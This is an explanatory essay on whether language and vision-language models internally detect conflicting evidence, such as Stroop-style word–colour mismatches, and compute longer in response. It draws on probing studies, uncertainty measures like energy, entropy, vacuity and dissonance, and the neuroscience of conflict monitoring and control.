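# Can AI models detect conflict in their own representations and spend more computation on it?

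## The question and the terms it rests on

The Stroop task is a psychological test in which a person sees the name of one colour printed in another and has to name the colour of the ink. When the word RED appears in blue, the right answer is "blue". Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, found that students took 74 percent longer to name a hundred ink colours when the ink spelled out conflicting words than when it filled plain squares. The word brings up "red", the ink brings up "blue", and a person can say only one of them. Psychologists call this state conflict. A common explanation for the slowing is that some process in the brain detects the two incompatible responses and signals that more control is needed.

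Artificial neural networks, including the large language models behind chat assistants, also receive conflicting evidence. A document may contradict what a model learned in training, or a picture may not match its caption. The question is whether anything in the network detects the conflict while it computes, and whether the network then computes for longer. The question comes up in AI safety because a system that did both could spend more computation on contested judgements or pass them to a person.

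With people, an experimenter can time the answers and count the errors. Timing is of little use with a language model that answers in one word, because the model goes through the same number of processing steps for the word RED printed in blue as for RED printed in red. For a model, slowing down has to be defined differently, such as writing more text before the answer, and detecting conflict has to be defined in terms of the numbers inside the network.

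Errors are easier to compare. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, gave Stroop images to six models that take a picture and a written question and reply in text. Most of the models answered with the written word. The experimenters had deliberately worded the question loosely ("What color is the word in this image?"), so some of those answers are arguably fair readings of it. But Qwen2-VL named the ink colour in only 60 percent of the mismatched images when explicitly asked for it, and in 31 percent when a longer instruction told it to ignore the word. These models are small and now old. Models also lost far more accuracy than people did in *CogBattery*'s (2026) text version of the task, falling from 92.6 to 55.5 percent, while people fell from 97.6 to 92.5 percent. The gap was smaller for models of 27 billion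 parameters or more.

An error is weak evidence of conflict, though, because the same wrong answer can occur with or without it. A model that answers "red" may have had both colours active in its internal state and chosen the wrong one. It may also have processed the word and barely represented the ink colour, in which case there was no conflict to detect.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

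A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's basic operation as predicting the next token from the ones before. To write a sentence, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. A vision-language model has an extra component that turns a picture into numbers the language model can process along with the words.

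Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Within a layer, a component called attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each vector on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the rule for layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step, as

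h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ−1) is the layer's input vector, h(ℓ) is its output vector, and h′(ℓ) is the input vector plus the output of attention. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to a shared memory because every layer can read from it and add to it. The network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. Its weights are set during training and stay the same from one input to the next.

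Because each layer adds its output to the vector, in the Stroop case one layer can add something that favours "red" and a later layer can add something that favours "blue". Both contributions stay in the vector unless a subsequent layer cancels one of them. The model turns the vector into a probability for each possible next token only after the last layer. A transformer can therefore represent two incompatible answers at once, but it takes experiments to find out whether it does so on a given input.

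### Where extra computation can come from

*Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that a standard transformer passes each token through exactly L layers. The designers choose L before training, so the model cannot use more layers for a harder token. Llama-3.1-8B uses 32 layers for the word "the" and 32 for the last digit of a long multiplication. Attention does more arithmetic when the text is long, but the number of sequential steps, where one result feeds into the next, stays the same. If a Stroop image put both answers into the residual stream by layer 20, the model would have twelve layers left to sort them out, the same number as for an easy image.

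More computation therefore has to come from one of three places. The model can produce more tokens before it answers. Each token requires a full pass through the layers, and later tokens can build on earlier ones. Designers can also change the network so that it uses some layers more than once. *Visual Enhanced Depth Scaling for Multimodal Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses a small routing network to pick out the hard tokens and send them through the same layer a second time. Finally, the software around the model can call it again, or call a different model, and compare the answers.

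Reasoning models spend more computation by generating more tokens. They are language models trained to write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before their answer. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) explains that both the trace and the answer come from ordinary next-token prediction. The training relies on problems whose answers a program can check. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem, the program compares the result with the known solution, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this automatic checking as one reason why training by reward became central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. This training rewards correct answers rather than the detection of conflict, so if it teaches a model to detect conflict in its own representations, it does so because detecting conflict helped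 the model answer correctly.

For the Stroop image, the model might write in its trace that the letters spell "red", that the question is about the ink color, and that the ink is blue. Ku and colleagues observe that writing text like this lets the model do more computation and also gives it new information to condition its answer on. If a longer trace leads to a better answer, either effect could be partly responsible.

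The length of the trace can vary from one question to the next. According to *Adaptive thinking*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model determines whether to reason before answering and for how long, and developers can also set an effort level. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* adds that this level also affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it gets before checking in with the user. At low effort, the model tends to request more context instead of working something out. Models that vary their own computation are therefore already in everyday use, but the cause of the variation is an open question. It could depend on a conflict between two answers inside the network, or only on how hard the question looks.

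### Reading activations with a probe

To find out whether activations contain certain information, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations h from one layer. For the Stroop case, they would run a model on many matched and mismatched images, record h for each, and fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for mismatches and low for matches. Then they would test the probe on new images. A weighted sum can compute very little by itself, so if the probe succeeds, the information was probably already in the activations in an accessible form.

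The usual measure of success is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives three mismatched images scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two matched images scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The mismatched image scores higher in five of the six pairs that combine one mismatched and one matched image, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

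In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes of this kind on five variants of small language models with three to eight billion parameters. The models were given arithmetic problems with two to four steps, and in some copies of each problem the researchers had silently replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. At the best layer, probes distinguished the corrupted copies from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every variant. Before the first layer, the AUROC at the last token was exactly 0.5, which is chance level, so the signal came from the network's computation and not from that token itself. Probes trained on four kinds of error also detected a fifth kind, always with an AUROC above 0.91, so it is unlikely that they had only learned to recognize particular kinds of mistakes.

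A successful probe shows what a researcher can extract. It does not show that the model relies on the same information, and Barez and colleagues warn that activations may hold leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never touch. One way to test for reliance is to remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The experimenter subtracts the part of the vector that lies along the probe's direction:

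h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the output changes, the model was probably using the information the probe found, although the subtraction may also have damaged something else. If the output stays the same, the network may have a second copy of that information elsewhere.

### Five links

The idea that AI models can detect conflict in their own representations and spend more computation on it combines five linked claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

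1. Conflict is present. While the model processes RED in blue, its activations support "red" and "blue" at the same time, which is a different state from having too little evidence for either.
2. The conflict leaves a readable signal. Some internal quantity, perhaps the score of a probe, rises when both answers are active.
3. The model itself can use the signal. Something later in its own computation depends on that quantity.
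4. The signal changes how much the model computes. The trace gets longer, say, or the network runs some layers again.
5. The extra computation improves the answer.

Psychologists call the middle steps of this chain monitoring and control. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of whether language models can assess and regulate their own processing, separates the two. A model would be monitoring if it used its conflict signal, and exercising control if it computed for longer as a result. According to the survey, researchers often use "metacognition" for a model reflecting on an answer and revising it. That usage is too loose here, because a model can write "let me check that again" without any conflict signal, only because such phrases were common in successful traces.

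Any of these claims can be true while the next one is false. Suppose a hospital uses a model to read admission forms, and a patient ticks "no allergies" but writes "penicillin" underneath. Both statements may be active in the network without raising any quantity that researchers know how to measure. Even if a probe detects the conflict, later layers may not use that information. If they do, the only effect may be a more cautious reply of the same length. And if the model writes a trace twice as long, the extra text may only give reasons to trust the ticked box.

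A researcher could also observe the extra computation but mistake its cause. Contradictory forms are likely to be longer and messier than others, and a model may write more about messy forms whether or not it detects the contradiction.

In the arithmetic experiments of Goel and colleagues, the models failed somewhere between representing a conflict and resolving it, but it is hard to say where. The probes that detected corrupted steps well were at chance, between 0.47 and 0.53, at predicting which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer. That alone does not prove that the models ignored the signal, since a signal equally strong in every corrupted problem cannot pick out the ones that go wrong. The absence of hedging more strongly suggests that they did: the four variants without a reasoning mode produced none in 258 responses each. In the fifth variant, Qwen3-4B with its reasoning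 mode switched on, the responses used about five times as many tokens, yet accuracy on corrupted problems was 1.2 percent, against 27.9 percent with the mode off. Some of that loss was unrelated to the planted errors, because accuracy on clean problems also fell, from 29.1 to 12.8 percent. A wrong number in the text is also not quite the same as a Stroop conflict, because the probe may have responded to something wrong without the right number ever being active as a rival. Goel and colleagues claim only that the signal is decodable, and leave to future work the interventions on activations that would show whether the models use it.

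## What conflict is, and how it differs from not knowing

A model that gives two answers equal probability may be in conflict, with strong evidence for both, or ignorant, with hardly any evidence for either. Thinking for longer may help a model in conflict weigh the evidence it has, but it won't give an ignorant model the facts it lacks, such as the blood type of a patient whose records it has never seen.

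### Conflict as energy

*Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) defines conflict as the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations. The paper uses small simulated networks from earlier research, in which each unit has an activity level and raises or lowers the activity of other units through weighted connections. In these networks, two representations are incompatible if they inhibit each other. For example, in the network for the Stroop task, a connection with a negative weight joins the output units for "red" and "green", so each lowers the other's activity.

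To measure conflict, Botvinick and colleagues used a quantity called energy, which John Hopfield had defined for neural networks in 1982. If a_i is the activity of unit i, w_ij is the weight between units i and j, and each pair counts once, then

E = −Σ w_ij a_i a_j

With two units and a weight of −1 between them, the energy is the product of their activities. Activities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, because one answer clearly dominates. Activities of 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.42. Activities of 0.1 and 0.1 give only 0.01, because neither unit is very active, even though they are evenly matched.

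Energy meets the three requirements that the psychologist Daniel Berlyne had earlier proposed for a measure of conflict. It rises with both the activity and the number of the competing representations. For example, two units at 0.5 have an energy of 0.25, while three units at 0.5 form three pairs and have an energy of 0.75. For a given total activity, energy is highest when the competitors are equally active. It is 0.42 for units at 0.7 and 0.6, and 0.4225 for two units at 0.65.

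In their simulation of the Stroop task, Botvinick and colleagues added a unit whose activity equalled the energy of the output units, and in later simulations they used its signal to adjust control. The unit was more active when the word and the ink colour differed than when they matched. But it also became active early in every trial, including the matched ones, because the output units have a resting activity above zero. An energy reading therefore means little until a researcher compares it with one from a similar case without conflict.

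The formula can't be applied directly to a language model. In the Stroop network, each colour has its own unit, and the designers chose which units inhibit each other. A transformer has no ready-labelled unit for "red", and no single connection whose weight shows that "red" excludes "blue". Researchers have to find out how the model represents each answer and decide which answers are incompatible. The definition's requirement that both answers be strongly active at once still applies.

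### Why entropy cannot separate conflict from ignorance

A more familiar measure of uncertainty is entropy, which depends only on the probabilities p_k of the possible answers:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

With two answers, entropy runs from 0 bits, when one answer is certain, to 1 bit, when each has a probability of 0.5. Applying it to the activities above requires converting them into probabilities, for example by dividing each by their total. The pair 0.7 and 0.6 then has an entropy just under 1 bit, while the pair 0.1 and 0.1 has exactly 1 bit. The barely active pair therefore counts as more conflicted, because dividing by the total removes the overall level of activity. Berlyne avoided this problem by multiplying entropy by the average activity, which gives about 0.65 for the active pair and 0.10 for the other. Botvinick and colleagues preferred energy because it needs no conversion into probabilities.

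The same problem arises with evidence. Fifty reports that a restaurant is open and fifty that it is closed give a probability of 0.5 that it is open, the same as having no reports at all. Subjective logic, a formalism for reasoning under uncertainty, distinguishes these cases by recording how much evidence there is. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) calls a lack of evidence vacuity, and calls contradictory beliefs based on separate pieces of evidence dissonance.

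Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, applied this formalism to neural networks. Suppose there are K possible answers and the evidence for answer k is e_k, which is zero or more. Let S be the total evidence plus K. Then

- the belief in answer k is b_k = e_k / S
- the vacuity is u = K / S
- the expected probability of answer k is p_k = (e_k + 1) / S

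The beliefs and the vacuity always add up to 1. For dissonance, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*, first define how evenly two beliefs balance:

Bal(b_j, b_i) = 1 − |b_j − b_i| / (b_j + b_i)

This is 1 when the beliefs are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. Dissonance weights each belief by its average balance with the others:

diss = Σ_i b_i · [Σ_{j≠i} b_j Bal(b_j, b_i)] / [Σ_{j≠i} b_j]

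With only two answers, the dissonance is twice the smaller belief. With fifty pieces of evidence for each answer, S is 102, each belief is 50/102, or 0.49, and the dissonance is 0.98. The vacuity is 2/102, or about 0.02. With no evidence, S is 2, the vacuity is 1 and both beliefs are zero. Zhao and colleagues set the dissonance to zero in this case.

| Evidence for A : for B | Probability of A | Entropy (bits) | Vacuity | Dissonance |
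|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 : 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90 : 10 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Many cases involve both conflict and not knowing. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) maps dissonance (conflicting evidence) and vacuity (lack of evidence) onto pictures. One image with evidence for both "cat" and "dog" had a dissonance of 0.70 and a vacuity of 0.28.

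Machine learning researchers often divide uncertainty into an aleatoric part, from randomness in the data, and an epistemic part, from the limits of the model's knowledge. Zhao and colleagues argue that this division does not separate conflict from ignorance, because the aleatoric part is high and the epistemic part low in both cases. This is slightly overstated. With two possible answers, their definitions give an epistemic part of about 0.28 bits when there is no evidence and less than 0.01 bits when there are 50 pieces of evidence for each answer, though this difference is much smaller than the difference in vacuity (lack of evidence). In their experiments on six datasets of linked items, dissonance (conflicting evidence) was the best measure for finding items that the network had misclassified, and vacuity was the best for finding items of a kind missing from the training data.

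These results come from networks designed to output amounts of evidence. A language model ends with a softmax, a function that turns a score for each token (a logit) into a probability. With only two tokens, scores of 10 and 10 give the same probabilities as scores of 1 and 1. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, argue that this step discards information about the strength of the evidence, and they estimate uncertainty from the logits. However, the usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit does not change it. The objective therefore does not force the overall level of the logits to follow the amount of evidence, although it may do so in practice.

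Entropy can even fall when a model sees conflicting evidence. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) measured the entropy of models' internal distribution over possible stances, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after showing them such evidence. For Qwen3.5-9B, entropy fell from 0.68 to 0.46 on a claim about blue light and from 0.65 to 0.43 on one about ice baths. For Llama-3.3-70B, it rose on some topics and fell on others. A monitor that relied on entropy would have reported less conflict in Qwen just after it saw the conflicting evidence.

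### The kinds of conflict found in models

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses a classification by Xu and colleagues that covers the first three kinds of conflict below. The others involve pictures and instructions.

- Context against memory. The prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, but the model learned in training that it is Warsaw.
- One document against another. A search returns two pages that give different dates for the same treaty.
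- Memory against itself. The training data contained two versions of a fact, and the model gives one or the other depending on the wording of the question.
- One modality against another. The caption mentions a green bus and the photograph shows a red one.
- One instruction or value against another. A company tells its chatbot to keep replies under fifty words, and a customer asks for every side effect of a drug.

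A model's context can conflict with its memory only if it has the memory. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models prompts like the one about Poland, for six types of fact. Some smaller models almost never gave the memorised answer when the prompt contradicted it. A strong preference for the prompt could explain this, but so could having no memory of the fact. The researchers also asked for the same facts without the false statement. When asked who wrote a book, all the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled nothing, so they had no stored answer that could compete with the prompt. For capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85 percent or more, and Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that prompt and memory do compete for these facts. However, recall without the false statement only shows that competition is possible.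 A model might know that the capital is Warsaw and still not retrieve it once the prompt has supplied "London".

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, deliberately created conflict in a model's memory. They trained GPT-2 XL further on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that differed in one fact, such as the university they attended. They trained a comparison model on the same data without the contradicting biographies, then read off which next word each layer favoured. The entropy of these predictions fell similarly in both models until layer 40 of 48. After that, it kept falling towards 0 in the comparison model but rose towards 1 in the model with the contradictions. Entropy is informative here because both models had learned about the same people, so ignorance can hardly explain the gap.

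Conflicts between instructions differ from the other kinds because they can occur without any statement being false. The company and the customer both made clear requests, and the chatbot cannot fully satisfy both. More evidence about the drug would not help. The chatbot needs a rule for whose request comes first, or a reply that gives each of them part of what they wanted.

### Objective and effective conflict

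A contradiction can sit in a prompt without affecting the model. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, therefore define conflict twice. They start from three sources of knowledge: the picture, the text, and what the model learned in training. Each source K_i supports a set F(K_i) of simple factual statements. The conflict between two sources is the set of pairs of statements that cannot both be true:

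C_ij = {(ψ_i, ψ_j) : ψ_i ∈ F(K_i), ψ_j ∈ F(K_j), ψ_i ⊥ ψ_j}

An input x has an objective conflict, written Cᵒ_ij(x) = 1, if it gives rise to such a contradiction. This depends on the input and on what the model has learned, and not on anything that happens while the model works on the question. There is an effective conflict at step t, written Cᵉ_ij(t | x) = 1, if the model is relying on incompatible facts at that step and its internal state reflects this. Objective conflict does not guarantee effective conflict:

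P(Cᵉ_ij(t | x) = 1 | Cᵒ_ij(x) = 1) < 1

Tang and colleagues collected about 7,500 reasoning traces from three vision-language models, on inputs that each contained one contradiction. The contradiction became effective somewhere in the trace in 78, 79 and 90 percent of the samples, depending on the model, but passages in conflict made up only 4 to 7 percent of the tokens. In two of the models, contradictions between the picture and the model's prior knowledge became effective least often, in 60 and 64 percent of samples. The researchers designed the inputs to provoke conflict, so the figures are not estimates of how often it happens in ordinary use.

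Tang and colleagues' labels for effective conflict do not quite fit their definition, which concerns the model's internal state. The labels came from another language model that marked conflicting passages in the written traces, so a sample in which both facts were active counted as free of effective conflict if the trace never showed it. They also trained probes on the activations, but with these same labels.

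The Stroop task falls outside this scheme. It is true both that the word spells "red" and that the ink is blue. These facts conflict only because each suggests a different answer to the question about colour. Botvinick and colleagues' definition covers this case because it defines conflict by whether the active representations are incompatible as responses. It covers clashing instructions for the same reason.

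### Interference from shared representations

Some conflicts arise from how a network represents things, even if nothing in the input is contradictory. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem* (Campbell, Rane et al., 2024) compares two ways of representing coloured shapes. A conjunctive scheme has a separate representation for each combination, such as "red square", so it needs a hundred for ten colours and ten shapes. A compositional scheme has twenty, one for each colour and one for each shape, and combines them as needed. It also generalises better, because what the network learns about red applies to every red object.

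The compositional scheme becomes ambiguous when several objects appear together. A red square and a green circle activate "red", "square", "green" and "circle", and so do a red circle and a green square. The network cannot tell the two scenes apart unless it also keeps track of which colour goes with which shape. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. People also make such mistakes when they have to answer very quickly, and may report a red square when the picture shows a green square and a red circle.

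Objects that share features interfere most, a principle that Ku and colleagues take from work by Musslick and Cohen, among others. To see why, suppose in a simplified case that each feature is a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, each object is the sum of its colour and shape, and the scene is the sum of its objects. To look for a purple heart, the network takes the dot product of the scene with "purple + heart". A purple heart scores 2, a purple star or a blue heart scores 1, and a green circle scores 0. A scene with a purple star and a blue heart therefore scores 2, the same as a scene with just one purple heart, and adding green circles doesn't change the score. Real models have more information than this, because they keep separate vectors for different patches of the image.

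Campbell and colleagues looked for this pattern in four older models: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. When the target had a unique colour, such as a green circle among red ones, the models found it every time, even among 50 distractors. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90 percent with five objects and fell substantially with more. The number of objects alone cannot explain the drop, because it made no difference in the easy search. In a counting task, the models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same.

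The researchers also asked for descriptions of whole scenes and counted the feature triplets in each. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because the X and one triangle share a colour and the two triangles share a shape. Such a triplet could lead a model to report a yellow X. Scenes with more triplets produced more errors. Campbell and colleagues take these errors as a sign that the models have compositional representations, since a model with a separate code for each combination would have nothing to mix up. They build on a theory by Frankland, Webb and Cohen, in which using representations that generalise limits the ability to handle several things at once. If so, handling things one at a time should help. When the researchers spread the objects of a puzzle over several images, GPT-4v's accuracy at listing all their features rose from 85 to 100 percent.

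Since these models were proprietary, Campbell and colleagues could only infer the representations from the errors. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, measured the representations directly in three open models. They showed the models many images of, say, a purple heart, averaged the resulting activations and subtracted the overall average to get a vector for "purple heart". In a search task, they then compared the target's vector with that of the most similar distractor. The more the two overlapped, the more often the models missed a target that was present (correlations with accuracy between −0.90 and −0.97) or reported one that was absent (between −0.69 and −0.88). These correlations are probably stronger than they would be for single trials, because the researchers first grouped the trials by similarity. With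 the most reliable method, swapping one colour's vector for another changed the colour that the models reported in 85 to 96 percent of attempts, so the models do use these vectors. The overlap plausibly causes the errors, but the evidence for this is only correlational.

Interference can lead to conflict. In another task, Savietto and colleagues asked which of several coloured squares was most like a target colour. When several squares had vectors close to the target's, the winning answer's logit stood out less from the others. Interference can also cause an error without conflict, for example if the features of three objects combine into a yellow X and no competing description is active.

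### Four hard cases

A confidently wrong model is often not in conflict. Sensoy and colleagues rotated an image of the digit 1, and a standard network classified it with high probability as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees. If the unit for "2" has an activity of 0.95 and the unit for "1" has 0.02, the energy is only 0.019. The uncertainty of the researchers' evidential network rose as the digit turned, but this was vacuity, a lack of evidence for any answer, because the network had never learned from rotated digits. A high probability at the output also does not rule out earlier conflict, since two answers may compete in the middle layers and leave no trace at the output. Whether a researcher finds conflict therefore depends on where they measure.

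A tie between equally good answers counts as conflict. Botvinick and colleagues simulated a task in which a person sees the start of a word and has to complete it. The letters "FI" activated FISH, FIND, FINE and FIRE, all correct, and the energy rose much higher and lasted much longer than when the network read a complete word. The network sometimes got stuck between two words, but the energy was still higher after the researchers changed the connections to prevent this. A strong conflict signal therefore does not mean that the model is about to make a mistake. In a language model, "car" and "automobile" compete as next tokens but are the same answer, so researchers who want to measure conflict between answers have to group the tokens by meaning first.

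Evidence that leaves two answers open can be conflicting or vague. Suppose a doctor is choosing between measles and rubella. If one test points to measles and another to rubella, the evidence conflicts. If the only finding is a rash that fits both, it supports "measles or rubella" without favouring either. Jøsang and colleagues call this vagueness, and give the example of a colour-blind person who can see that a ball is red or green but not which. *Hyper Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Composite Classification Uncertainty* (2024) describes networks that can assign evidence to a set of answers and so measure vagueness separately. A network with one output per answer has to divide the evidence from the rash between the two diseases, which makes it look like conflicting evidence. A question with two readings, such as "What color is the word in this image?", is closer to true conflict, because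 each reading has a well-supported answer. But the conflict is about what the person meant, so analysing the image further will not resolve it.

The last case is a contradiction that never becomes active. The hospital patient who ticked "no allergies" and wrote "penicillin" underneath has created an objective conflict. But if the model represents only the ticked box by the time it answers, there is no effective conflict, and the energy is close to zero. The model's internal state could look just as it would if the form were consistent. A monitor that uses only the strength of competing answers could not detect the problem unless something, such as a second reading of the form, first brought the handwritten note back into the computation.

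## How people detect conflict and adjust

In the Stroop task, people cope better with words that don't match their ink colour when such mismatches are frequent than when they are rare. After a mistake, they answer more slowly and more accurately for the next few trials. They seem to be exerting more control, for example by attending more closely to the ink colour, but this doesn't explain how they register that more control is needed. Botvinick and colleagues objected that earlier theories treated control as a homunculus, a little person in the head who knows when to step in. Their conflict monitoring theory instead proposes a feedback loop in which the level of conflict, measured as energy, raises or lowers control.

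### The feedback loop

Botvinick and colleagues simulated the loop in several tasks. The easiest to follow is the flanker task, in which a person sees five letters and presses one button if the middle letter is S and another if it is H. In the compatible string SSSSS, every letter calls for the same button. In the incompatible string SSHSS, the outer letters call for the wrong one, and people are slower and make more errors. According to the theory, four things happen:

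1. Two pathways compete. The middle letter activates the response for H, while the outer letters activate the response for S.
2. A monitor measures the competition as the energy of the two response units, added up over the whole trial.
3. The total updates the strength of control.
4. Control biases the next trial by directing more attention to the middle letter.

The third step follows the equation

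C(t+1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)(αE(t) + β)

Here C(t) is the strength of control on trial t, E(t) is the energy from that trial, and α and β convert energy to the scale of the control signal. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old control carries over, so conflict from several trials ago still has a small effect. For the flanker task, Botvinick and colleagues used λ = 0.5, α = 4.41 and β = 1.08, and kept C between 0 and 3. The attention unit for the middle letter receives an input of C, and the units for the left and right sides each receive (3 − C)/2. Attention is therefore spread evenly when C is 1 and goes entirely to the middle letter when C is 3.

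Suppose control starts at 1.50 and the first trial is incompatible, with an energy of 0.40. Control then becomes 0.5 × 1.50 + 0.5 × (4.41 × 0.40 + 1.08), or 2.17. The table continues the example for two more trials, with energies chosen for illustration.

| Trial | Letters | Control during the trial | Energy | Control for the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SSHSS | 1.50 | 0.40 | 2.17 |
| 2 | HHSHH | 2.17 | 0.25 | 2.18 |
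| 3 | SSSSS | 2.18 | 0.05 | 1.74 |

After the first trial, the input to each side falls from 0.75 to 0.41, so the outer letters interfere less on the second trial. The energy is lower but still high enough to keep control at the same level. The third trial produces hardly any conflict, so control relaxes.

With this loop in place, the simulated network reproduced a pattern that Gratton, Coles and Donchin had found in people in 1992. After an incompatible trial, responses were faster on incompatible trials and slower on compatible ones. The slowing makes sense because a person who ignores the outer letters of SSSSS loses their help. Psychologists use the term "conflict adaptation" for the improvement on a conflict trial that follows another conflict trial.

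The network responds slowly on a conflict trial such as SSHSS because the two response units inhibit each other, so the winning unit takes longer to reach the level of activity that triggers a response. This would happen even without a monitor. A slow answer to a hard question is therefore poor evidence that anything has detected a conflict, and experiments on the theory mainly measure what happens on the next trial.

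The simulation of mistakes comes closer to deliberately spending more time. In this network, a priming input holds both response units near the threshold before the stimulus appears, which makes responses fast but error-prone. Botvinick and colleagues gave α a negative value, so that high conflict reduces the priming. The units then start further from the threshold, so the next response is slower and more accurate.

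### Separating detection from control

Much of the evidence concerns the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Brain scans have shown that it is more active when a colour word and its ink colour differ than when they match. This result is equally consistent with the region detecting conflict and with it applying the control needed to overcome conflict.

Carter and colleagues (2000), in *Parsing Executive Processes*, separated the two possibilities by varying how often mismatches occurred. People did the Stroop task in a scanner, with frequent mismatches in some blocks and rare ones in others. Frequent mismatches should keep control high and so reduce the conflict each one causes. If the anterior cingulate applies control, a mismatch should activate it more when mismatches are frequent. If it detects conflict, a mismatch should activate it more when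 they are rare. People responded faster to mismatches when these were frequent, and the anterior cingulate was more active when they were rare. Carter and colleagues concluded that the region evaluates the need for control rather than applying it.

The same reasoning applies across trials. Botvinick, Nystrom and colleagues (1999), in *Conflict Monitoring Versus Selection-for-Action in Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, scanned people during the flanker task. The anterior cingulate was less active on incompatible trials that followed another incompatible trial than on those that followed a compatible one, even though control should have been stronger.

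Applying control seems to depend more on the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes. In *Dissociating the Role of the Dorsolateral Prefrontal and Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, MacDonald, Cohen and colleagues (2000) told people before each Stroop trial whether to name the colour or read the word, then showed the word 12.5 seconds later. During the wait, part of the left prefrontal cortex was more active when people were preparing to name the colour, the harder task. The anterior cingulate responded later, when people saw mismatched words.

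These experiments locate two functions in the brain but do not show a link between them. In *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control* (2004), Kerns, Cohen and colleagues tested whether activity in the first region predicts activity in the second. They scanned 23 people doing the Stroop task, with a new word every three seconds, and excluded trials that repeated the previous trial's colour or word. When the word and its colour did not match, people responded 56 milliseconds faster if the previous trial was also a mismatch than if it was a match. When the word and colour matched, the previous trial made almost no difference (1.4 milliseconds).

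People tended to respond faster to a mismatch when their anterior cingulate had been more active on the previous one. Anterior cingulate activity also predicted right prefrontal activity on the following trial, even after the researchers controlled for activity in a temporal lobe region that also responded to the task. That makes a general rise in effort or alertness a less likely explanation. Kerns and colleagues acknowledge that another region could drive both the cingulate and the prefrontal cortex, and that their results do not show how a conflict signal leads to stronger control.

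### Slowing after errors

Conflict can occur during an error, even though the person has already chosen a response. In fast tasks, many errors are premature. The brain keeps processing the stimulus after the finger has started to move, and the correct response becomes active while the wrong one is still under way.

Botvinick and colleagues cite a flanker experiment by Gehring and Fencsik in which people gave each response with a different hand, so the researchers could record muscle activity for each response separately. When people corrected an error, the wrong and correct responses typically overlapped. The error-related negativity, an electrical signal that scalp electrodes pick up shortly after an error begins, coincided with this overlap. In another experiment, people had to wait two seconds before responding, long enough for any competition between responses to end, and their errors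 did not produce this signal.

The theory explains slowing after errors in the same way as conflict adaptation. In Laming's 1968 experiments, people judged which of two lines they were seeing. Their errors were faster than their average response, their next few responses were slower and more accurate, and their performance then gradually returned to normal. Gehring and colleagues later found that people responded more slowly after errors with a larger electrical signal. The simulated network showed both patterns.

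However, the theory's originators, Botvinick, Cohen and Carter, acknowledged in *Conflict Monitoring and Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2004) that some findings challenged its account of how the brain processes errors. The account also covers only errors that the person's own processing later contradicts.

### Is it conflict or time?

People take longer on conflict trials, and a brain region that is active throughout a task shows more total activity when the task takes longer. In 2011, Grinband and colleagues argued that this explains the scans. In their Stroop data, activity in the medial frontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, rose with response time. Once they accounted for response time, activity did not depend on whether the word and colour matched. Activity also rose with how long people looked at a flickering pattern, with no decision to make.

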